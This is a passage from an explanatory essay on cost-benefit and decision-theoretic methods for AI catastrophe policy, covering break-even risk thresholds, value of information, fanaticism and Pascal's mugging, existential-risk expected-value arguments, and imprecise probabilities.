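| $1 billion | 200 |
| $100 billion | 2 |
| $340 trillion | 0.00059 |

Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. Companies and insurers can count million-dollar incidents as they happen. LEAP's median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, so the condition of two $100 billion incidents in a decade is hard to meet. The last row still depends on judgement because it concerns catastrophes that haven't happened and so can't be counted.

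The programme's benefits can come from more than one row. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become routine as companies connect AI agents to already complex systems. He takes the argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is little time to correct errors. If routine incidents would cost $100 billion over the decade, preventing a tenth of them would recover half the programme's cost and halve the break-even probability of catastrophe, to 0.029%.

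RAND has also published a break-even figure for a much more drastic policy, forgoing autonomous AI until 2045. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) estimates that benefits outside the model, such as greater safety or stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States economy, this is $36 trillion to $84 trillion.

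The 2.9% threshold in the three-option example depends heavily on the restriction costing only $2 trillion. If the restriction cost $36 trillion and still removed 30% of the risk, it would be the best option only above a risk of about 53%. A restriction strict enough to cost that much might remove more of the risk, but even if it removed all of it, the threshold would be about 12%.

Jones makes a break-even argument when he tells Gilson that even a 1% risk would justify "actions that are economically large and meaningful". In the three-option example, a 1% risk justifies the programme, whose benefit would be 17 times its cost. The restriction is also economically large, but at 1% it costs twice the roughly $1 trillion in expected losses it prevents.

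### Varying the probability and the policy effect together

A break-even probability is only as good as the other numbers in the formula. If the programme has a risk reduction share of 1% instead of 10%, its break-even probability rises from 0.059% to 0.59%. A two-way analysis varies both inputs at once. Here is the programme's expected net benefit compared with doing nothing:

| Risk reduction share | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 5% |
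|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$20 billion | −$18 billion | −$3 billion |
| 1% | −$18 billion | −$3 billion | $150 billion |
| 10% | −$3 billion | $150 billion | $1,680 billion |

The same values repeat along the diagonals because only the product of the two inputs matters. An expert who thinks catastrophe is likely but hard to prevent, with a risk of 20% and a share of 0.5%, expects the same $340 billion benefit as one who gives a risk of 1% and a share of 10%. A large disagreement about the probability may therefore be irrelevant to the policy, and people who agree on the probability may still have good reason to disagree about the programme if their estimates of the share differ.

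A lower share also narrows the range of probabilities over which the programme is best. With a share of 1%, that range is only 0.59% to 2.0%. Doing nothing would then be best at the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and the restriction still would be at the AI experts' 3%.

Low shares are worth trying because a measure that would remove 10% of the risk on paper will remove much less if agencies can't enforce it. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a Delphi study from early 2025 in which 24 US experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts had limited optimism about whether most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and they became more sceptical over the three rounds. They weren't estimating risk reduction shares, so their answers can't replace the 10%.

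Leaving out the share of the risk that the spending removes can also make a conclusion look more robust than it is. Growiec and Prettner find that their planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk of extinction, even using the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism about that risk. The finding holds for a wide range of probabilities, but only if the money removes the risk completely.

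### Policies that might increase the risk

The share could be negative, for instance if a restriction moved AI development to less careful countries. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

Suppose the restriction removes 30% of the risk if it works but increases the risk by 50% if it backfires. With a probability *h* of backfiring, its expected share is

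$$r = 0.3(1-h) - 0.5h = 0.3 - 0.8h$$

| Chance of backfiring | Expected share | Restriction is best if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 22% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 14% | 14.6% |
| 25% | 10% | Never |
| 50% | −10% | Never |

If the restriction has a 25% chance of backfiring, it is expected to remove no more risk than the programme does, and it costs a hundred times as much, so it cannot be the best option however high the estimate of the risk. If the chance is 50%, a higher risk makes the restriction a worse option, because there is more risk for it to increase. Experts who want to influence the decision would do better to study how the restriction might backfire than to refine their estimates of *p*.

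Safety measures could also make a catastrophe larger while making it less likely. If they prevent small failures, people may trust AI with more power before a serious failure happens. A programme that lowered the probability by 10% but raised the loss by 12% would increase the expected loss by about 0.8%, since 0.9 × 1.12 = 1.008. This effect is speculative, but an analyst who holds the loss fixed would miss it.

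### The value of better information

When the best option depends on which estimate is right, a government can pay for research before it decides. It should pay no more than the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected cost of its best choice now minus the expected cost if it could learn the truth before choosing.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, so without more information the government should impose the restriction, at an expected total cost of $9.14 trillion. If it learned that the risk was 1%, it would run the programme instead, at a cost of $3.08 trillion. If it learned that the risk was 5%, it would keep the restriction, at a cost of $13.90 trillion. In trillions of dollars, the information is therefore worth

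$$9.14 - \frac{3.08 + 13.90}{2} = 0.65$$

or $650 billion. All of this value comes from the case in which the risk is 1%, because learning that it is 5% wouldn't change what the government does. For the same reason, if the risk were equally likely to be 0.2% or 2%, learning which would be worth nothing, even though the uncertainty would be larger.

Real research gives less certain answers. If a study has an 80% chance of identifying the right figure, a result of "1%" should lead the government to estimate 1.8%, and a result of "5%" should lead it to estimate 4.2%. The government would run the programme after one result and impose the restriction after the other, so the study is useful, but its value falls to about $380 billion.

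Waiting for the study's result also has a cost. Suppose the study takes the first year of a ten-year policy, the government runs the programme in the meantime, and both the risk and the costs fall evenly over the ten years. The delay then costs $142 billion if the risk is 5%, but nothing if it is 1%, because the programme was the right choice anyway. The average is $71 billion, so perfect information would still be worth about $580 billion. The conclusion would be different if a restriction only worked when governments imposed it early.

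The same method can estimate the value of knowing in advance whether one of the "cruxes" from the adversarial collaboration will come true. In the three-option example, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 1% to 3.37% if a crux came true, and switching to the restriction would then save about $312 billion. She gives the crux a one-in-five chance, so knowing the answer in advance is worth a fifth of that saving, or $62 billion, which is far more than it costs to test whether an AI system can copy itself.

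Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of these probabilities in policy, but in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal. They could not accept the value-of-information calculation's $650 billion estimate, because the calculation uses probabilities. But they would fund some of the same research as a government that accepts the method.

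### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces an error that varying the inputs one or two at a time doesn't reveal. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe three options, each worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average. Whoever chooses that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

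Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper replaced some wrong figures for cases in which the options have different true values. It was still true that disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because an option that is much better than the others can be chosen without being overestimated.

Suppose a government compares 20 proposed AI safety programmes. Their true net benefits average $50 billion with a standard deviation of $30 billion, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of $60 billion. The highest estimate will be about $175 billion on average. To correct it, the analyst shrinks each estimate *x* towards the average μ:

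$$\text{corrected value} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-\mu)$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is that of the errors. The fraction is 900/(900 + 3,600), or 0.2, so the corrected value is 50 + 0.2 × 125 = $75 billion. If the estimates left out $100 billion of that programme's costs, the correction makes it look wasteful instead of worthwhile.

Shrinking the estimates can change their ranking, unless all of them are equally reliable. Suppose one programme has an estimated value of $100 billion with an error of $30 billion, and another has an estimated value of $150 billion with an error of $90 billion. Shrinking reduces these values to $75 billion and $60 billion, so the government should choose the programme with the lower original estimate. This matters for AI policy because the proposals with the largest claimed benefits often have the least evidence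 behind them.

The analyst needs a prior, which here means the average and spread of the true values. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole set of options. In the example, the 20 estimates would have a standard deviation of about $67 billion. If the analyst knows that the errors have a standard deviation of $60 billion, the true values must have one of about $30 billion, since 67² − 60² is roughly 30². This works less well for AI policy, because nobody knows the size of the errors. The analyst could instead base the prior on past safety regulations, but someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it will reject the comparison.

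Errors in the probability of catastrophe can have the same effect. In the three-option example, a government imposes the restriction only if it estimates the risk at above 2.9%. Even if estimates are right on average, those above a threshold are more often too high than those below it. The same is true of a list like the one in Axios, which names the five catastrophes rated most probable out of 24. Wording or chance is more likely to have raised the estimates for those five than for the rest.

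### Signs of a robust or fragile result

The easiest check is how far the current estimate is from each threshold. An estimate of 1% would have to fall by a factor of 17 before doing nothing was better than the programme, but rise by a factor of only 2.9 before the restriction was better. The case for doing something is therefore much more robust than the case for choosing the programme over the restriction.

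A small change in the inputs can reverse a result near a threshold. With the XPT experts' 3% estimate, the restriction is best by only $60 billion, and a 3% rise in its price would make the next option better. But a small error does little harm there, because the two options have almost the same expected cost. Estimates that lie far apart on either side of a threshold, such as 1% and 5%, are a bigger concern for a government, because choosing the wrong option then costs more than $1 trillion.

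A result is also suspect when the best option changes with something unrelated to AI. With the five experts' estimates, replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds changed the best option from the restriction to the programme. With the public's estimates, changing the answer format changed it from the programme to doing nothing. If the analyst reports only one pooling rule or one answer format, readers can't tell whether the result has this weakness.

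Analysts often test robustness by doubling and halving each input in turn. In the three-option example with a risk of 1%, the programme remains the best option whichever single input the analyst doubles or halves. But if the probability and the loss both double, the restriction becomes the best option. Testing inputs separately misses such combinations, which are plausible because someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely may also expect it to kill more people.

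## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

So far, the loss in the three-option example has included only people who would die in the catastrophe. Including everyone who would otherwise have been born later makes the loss so large that the probability hardly matters.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2013. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Now suppose a policy lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. It saves an expected

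$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

or 100 million lives. Bostrom's larger estimate includes minds that run on computers and comes to 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own wording implies only 10²⁰, a mismatch that puzzled the reader who posted *help me understand this expected value calculation* on a forum. The argument works with either figure.) He concludes that people who want to help humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

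Suppose the catastrophe in the three-option example were human extinction, and the government valued each of the 10¹⁶ lives at $10 million. The safety programme would then pay for itself at a risk of 2 in a trillion, and the restriction would be the best option above about 1 in 10 billion. Even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is more than 300 times higher than that. The restriction would therefore be the best option under every median estimate compared earlier, and the experts' disagreement would not affect the choice.

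### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this willingness to bet on tiny probabilities fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, some finite value *V* is large enough that a chance ε of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because *V* only needs to be larger than *v*/ε.

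In Wilkinson's example, a donor has $2,000. She can give it to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or use it to fund research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Her gift to the research would have a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. If fanaticism is true, she should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

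Pascal's mugging, a problem the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, shows how someone could exploit expected-utility reasoning by promising a large enough reward. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and says he will use magic powers to repay him tomorrow. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, and the wallet's contents are worth only one.

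Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a good defence when the mugger offers him 2,000 times the money in the wallet. He answers that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100. A bigger promise is worth less if its probability falls faster than the reward grows. He later loses the wallet because he names a fixed probability for the magic, and the mugger then chooses the reward.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a plague is coming and that £2, the price of a pint, would keep the only vaccine factory running. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities by 10¹⁶ lives gives ten expected lives saved for £2.

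### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing such bargains has a price too. In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he offers another swap on the same terms, with ten times the years and 0.999 times the probability. He keeps going:

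| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks excellent, yet after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. If she was right to make them all, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. If she should have stopped somewhere, she is timid, meaning that at that point she refuses to accept a slightly lower probability of winning for any gain, however large. The only other possibility is that her preferences are intransitive, with each ticket better than the one before but the last no better than the first. A dealer could then trade her through the tickets and back to the first, charging her for every swap.

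Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave intransitivity aside and find serious faults in both other positions. One problem for recklessness is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and exceeds any prize the gamble can pay. A reckless player would therefore rather give back whatever she wins and play again. Reckless people also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

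Timidity can make the best choice depend on events that no one can influence. Suppose there is a limit to how good the world can be, and happy civilisations in distant galaxies have already brought it close to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then make it almost no better.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds its alternatives worse. He doesn't trust the intuition against it, since people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

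His main arguments don't assume that people should maximise expected value. One of them concerns scale. Suppose that saving 1,000 lives for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people, but that a one-in-a-million chance of saving some huge number *N* is better than saving one life for certain. Multiplying the lives in the second comparison by 1,000 gives a choice between a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000*N* people and saving 1,000 for certain. The certain option is now at least as good, so the ranking changes with scale even though every life counts the same.

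To avoid this, someone could hold that a one-in-a-million chance of any prize is never better than a certain benefit, however trivial. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial prize at the higher, which Wilkinson also finds absurd.

Wilkinson also argues that adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome shouldn't change which option is best. Some theories that reject fanaticism break this rule, so a choice made today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Others keep the rule but can't rank some pairs of options, even when any discovery about the past would lead to the same ranking. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends this argument against later objections.

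These arguments show that rejecting fanaticism has implausible implications, such as that the right choice can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. But the St Petersburg gamble is still as strange as before, and a reader who finds fanaticism more absurd than that dependence can accept the dependence instead.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019) recommends this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, whatever is at stake, because people live only once. Someone who could repeat a gamble often enough would average roughly its expected value, but nobody lives long enough to do that with one-in-a-quadrillion bets. Wilkinson replies that this argument is weaker for moral decisions, because many people make them and the gains and losses average out across everyone.

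The rule of ignoring very small probabilities is hard to state precisely. With a threshold of one in a million, it would ignore every possible outcome of a lottery with ten million tickets, since each ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ordering the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But under their version, saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule either leads to fanatical verdicts again or makes preferences circular.

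A government that followed the rule would also neglect risks that add up. Suppose each of 10,000 laboratories has a one-in-two-million chance of releasing a deadly virus. Every laboratory could ignore its own risk, yet the chance of at least one release is about 0.5%. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores a possibility will not care whether its probability is small or much smaller.

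Petra Kosonen's essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* also discusses knowledge-based discounting, in which people ignore outcomes they know won't happen instead of using a probability threshold. This lets them dismiss Pascal's mugger, but it works less well when people disagree about what they know, since a sceptic may claim to know that AI will never threaten humanity.

### Bounded utility

Another way out is to keep expected utility but put a ceiling on utility. For example, the utility of saving *n* lives could be

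$$u(n) = \frac{n}{1 + n/B}$$

which is close to *n* when *n* is small and never exceeds *B*. If *B* is 10 billion, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million. Pascal can keep his wallet too. If no number of happy days can be worth more to him than a million, the mugger's best offer is worth a ten-billionth of a day.

A ceiling doesn't stop every mugging. With the same *B*, the pint in the pub is still worth up to 10⁻⁵ lives, or $100 at $10 million per life. The error there is in the probability, because one in a quadrillion is too high for a story that any stranger could invent about any drink.

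The choice of *B* also matters a great deal, and there is no obvious way to measure *B*. Raising it from 10 billion to 10 trillion makes Bostrom's reduction worth about 100,000 lives. If 100 billion good lives in the past count towards the total, saving one more person today is worth less than a hundredth as much as it would be otherwise. Another drawback is extreme caution. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone near the ceiling would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if that added one second of misery on tails.

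The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would stop looking for a rule that covers every case. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set aside without being irrational. Sensible governments may well behave this way, but the approach gives them no way to tell when a value is too large for decision theory.

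### Whether AI risk involves tiny probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare reasoning of Bostrom's kind to Pascal's wager. The comparison fits arguments that would still justify action if the probability were one in a quadrillion, but most published estimates of AI risk are far higher. At 1%, or even the superforecasters' 0.38%, extinction is more likely than many dangers that governments already spend money on, and the expected deaths among people alive today are enough to justify a programme to reduce the risk. Critics can still argue that the 1% is unfounded, but that objection is about the evidence for the estimate, not fanaticism.

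The probability that one policy or donation prevents a catastrophe can be much smaller. In the three-option example, the safety programme lowers a 1% risk to 0.9%, so it has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A forum post, *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, uses a reduction in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. If the effect is proportional to spending, $20 billion lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, and $1,000 lowers it by about one in five billion. The post multiplies the per-dollar figure by 1.4 × 10⁵² future lives and gets 3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. Its author once accepted this kind of reasoning but now questions it.

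EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on such causes is the same in kind as the case for voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but voting isn't considered fanatical, because the votes together certainly decide it. Similarly, 20 million people who each gave $1,000 could fund the $20 billion programme. If each of them ignored probabilities below one in a million, none would give, and the risk would stay 0.4 points higher. Anyone who discounts small probabilities should therefore apply the threshold to the joint effort. This reasoning doesn't justify paying the mugger, because even a million people handing over their wallets would almost certainly get nothing in return.

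### A constant risk in every century

Bostrom's calculation assumes that avoiding a catastrophe now would secure the next billion years. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* describes ways people have inflated estimates like this one. A simple model that both Thorstad and Ord discuss shows how much such estimates depend on later dangers.

Suppose every century that humanity survives has a value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future is

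$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + v(1-r)^3 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for the century and then faces the same prospects again, which comes to *v* + *V* = *v*/*r*. A policy that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Its benefit is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk cancels out. Here is a policy that removes 10% of this century's risk:

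| Risk per century | Fall in this century's risk | Value of surviving the century | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 100*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 10% | 1 point | 10*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 50% | 5 points | 2*v* | 0.1*v* |

If a policy removes a fixed fraction of the risk, it does not become more valuable when an expert raises her estimate from 1% to 50%, because the future it protects becomes shorter in the same proportion. A higher estimate raised the benefit in the three-option example because the loss there was fixed. If a policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher estimate lowers its value. With a billion lives per century and a 10% risk each century, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction saves about 100 expected lives, a million times fewer than he calculated.

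The model removes the astronomical numbers but still leaves a strong case for safety work, because a tenth of a century of human life is a great deal.

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which better institutions, settlements in space or safe AI would protect it. If the risk is *r* this century and *s* in every later one, surviving this century is worth *v*/*s* and the benefit becomes

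$$\frac{fr}{s}\,v$$

Now the expert's estimate for this century matters again. With *f* and *r* both at 10%, the benefit is 0.1*v* if later centuries are just as dangerous, *v* if their risk is 1%, and 100*v* if it is 0.01%.

This gives astronomical values only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there. Suppose it is 20% per century now and will eventually drop to 0.1%. If the drop comes right after this century, the benefit is 200*fv*. If it comes after ten centuries, the benefit is only about 28*fv*, because humanity would probably not survive that long. The LEAP and XPT forecasts of AI risk end in 2100, so they can't supply *s*. An advocate of the dangerous-period view has to defend a forecast about later centuries, which is harder to check than any of the experts' estimates.

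### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman derived an unlimited expected loss without assuming that 10¹⁶ lives were at stake. His argument is about how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size grows.

Suppose a loss ten times as large is always a tenth as likely. Losses of $10 trillion to $100 trillion then add as much to the expected loss as losses of $1 trillion to $10 trillion. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the expected loss has no limit. If a loss ten times as large were only a hundredth as likely, each range would add a tenth as much as the one before, and the expected loss would be finite. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, as in the first case.

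In Weitzman's model, climate damage *z* shrinks consumption to *e*<sup>−*z*</sup> of its normal level, and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With a curvature γ above 1, the expected loss of utility depends on

$$\int e^{(\gamma-1)z}\,p(z)\,dz$$

where *p*(*z*) is the probability density of the damage. A bell curve falls fast enough to keep this finite. A fat tail that shrinks only as a power of *z* doesn't, because the exponential outgrows it. Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid, since people have to estimate the spread of possible damage from limited data, and their uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely. Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" means society should pay almost anything today to protect future consumption. Weitzman didn't take it literally. He read it as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly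 on how the analyst treats the extremes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinite expected loss depends on special assumptions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero. Someone with such a utility function would give up nearly everything to avoid the smallest chance of having nothing, yet people accept a small risk of death every day when they drive to work. Assuming a minimum level of consumption makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends heavily on that minimum, as it did in Growiec and Prettner's model.

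For AI, the expected loss is finite if a government counts only the deaths of people alive today. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, a loss of $80,000 trillion at $10 million per death, and no AI disaster could kill more. Weitzman's warning still applies if the government also counts future generations, because the result will then depend mostly on the worst cases, for which there is the least evidence.

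### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, which is hard to know with 10¹⁶ lives at stake. Suppose a vaccination campaign is certain to save 1,000 people but also raises the chance of extinction by one in ten trillion, through a chain of events that nobody foresees. The expected loss of 1,000 future lives cancels the benefit. Bostrom accepts that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves.

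The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the unforeseeable effects of an action sometimes cancel out. Helping someone across the road delays a few drivers, which may change which children they later conceive, and one of those children could become a tyrant or a great scientist. Nobody has more reason to expect the tyrant than the scientist, so it is reasonable to ignore both. Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Preventing deaths from malaria affects population, economic growth and politics, and there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. The reasons on each side differ in kind, and nobody knows how to weigh them.

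Balfour's mugger makes a similar point about buying groceries, saying that driving to one shop slightly raises the chance of a crash with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal's descendant answers that the other shop's orange packaging might make some future leader more aggressive, and suggests that such stories balance out. The mugger replies that the two stories needn't be equally plausible, and that even the smallest difference in plausibility decides where an expected-utility maximiser should shop.

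Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that people who represent their opinions by a range of probabilities instead of one number may be unable to say whether it is better to give to the Against Malaria Foundation or to Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The long-run effects are so large and uncertain that some probabilities in the range favour one charity and some favour the other.

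AI policies are at least as exposed to this problem. A restriction on AI development might give researchers time to make the technology safe. It might also let a less careful country take the lead, or require surveillance powers that a later government uses to stay in power permanently. Suppose two experts agree that the restriction lowers the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points. One thinks it raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship, which both consider as bad as extinction, by 0.2 points, and the other thinks it raises that risk by 0.4. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the restriction saves an expected 10 trillion lives according to the first expert and loses 10 trillion according to the second. Its $2 trillion cost, equivalent to 200,000 lives at $10 million each, is too small to change either conclusion.

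## Deciding with a range of probabilities

An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0.01% and 25% holds an imprecise probability, which is a range or set of probabilities used in place of one number. The expected-utility formula requires a single number for each probability, so a government can either insist on one or replace expected utility with a rule that accepts ranges. Decision theorists have argued over which is better since the 1950s.

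### The case for a single probability

The main argument for a single probability comes from a theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. Ten years earlier, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had considered gambles with known probabilities, such as bets on dice. They showed that anyone whose choices between them obey a few axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility. Savage extended the result to gambles with unknown probabilities. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, there is exactly one probability for each event that makes her choices maximise expected utility. Someone who follows the postulates therefore acts as though she had a precise probability for an AI catastrophe, even if she has never thought of a number.

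Two of the postulates matter most here. One requires that she can compare any two options, and that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The other is the core of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result when some event happens, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. For example, if two AI laws would have identical effects if a war broke out, how good or bad those effects are should make no difference to which law is better.

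Another argument is that people can only rule out sure losses by making their probabilities follow the usual rules, such as that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Suppose someone gives a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to a dry day. She would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $60 for one worth $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $120 and gets back $100 whatever the weather.

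This argument is weaker than Savage's because it assumes that she has one price at which she would buy or sell a ticket. If her probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%, she can avoid a sure loss by refusing to buy the rain ticket for more than $10 or sell it for less than $80. The argument shows that her prices must be consistent with each other, but not that she must have a single price for each ticket.

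### Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Savage's theorem implies that a rational person would treat the two alike. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argued that many reasonable people don't treat them alike and don't wish to.

His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

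| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in what both bets pay on yellow.

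Ellsberg put his examples to leading decision theorists. Some made choices that fit the postulates, and others felt guilty about violating them. A third group, including Savage himself, understood the conflict and kept their choices anyway.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected to the usual choices, bets 1 and 4, by imagining a fair coin toss that decides which bet to take. Someone with those preferences should prefer taking bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails to taking bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. But both arrangements give exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, so they are equally good. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem. This is reasonable, since the coin removes the uncertainty that made bets 2 and 3 unattractive. But anyone who defends the usual choices still has to explain why the separate preferences stop mattering once a coin decides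 which bet to take.

People may also avoid betting on the unknown colours because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this explanation, which is consistent with Savage's theory. It also notes that in some experiments Ellsberg's pattern was rarer than people usually assume.

### A committee of probabilities

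Imprecise probabilities can make sense of Ellsberg's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person's opinion to a committee whose members each assign a precise probability to every event. If all the members give red a probability of one third, so does she. If their probabilities for black range from zero to two thirds, her opinion is that whole range, and she can reasonably be wary of betting on black.

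A range can also show how much evidence there is. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who knows nothing about the coin might both say 50%. With ranges, the first could say 50% and the second 0% to 100%. A single number leaves out this difference, which is large for AI catastrophes because there is so little evidence about them.

Precise judgements can lead to ranges too. If an expert gives probabilities *a* and *b* to two events but doesn't know how they are related, the probability that both happen can be anything in the range

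$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(a,\,b)$$

The attacker who had a 10% chance of getting past each of two defences has a 0% to 10% chance of getting past both.

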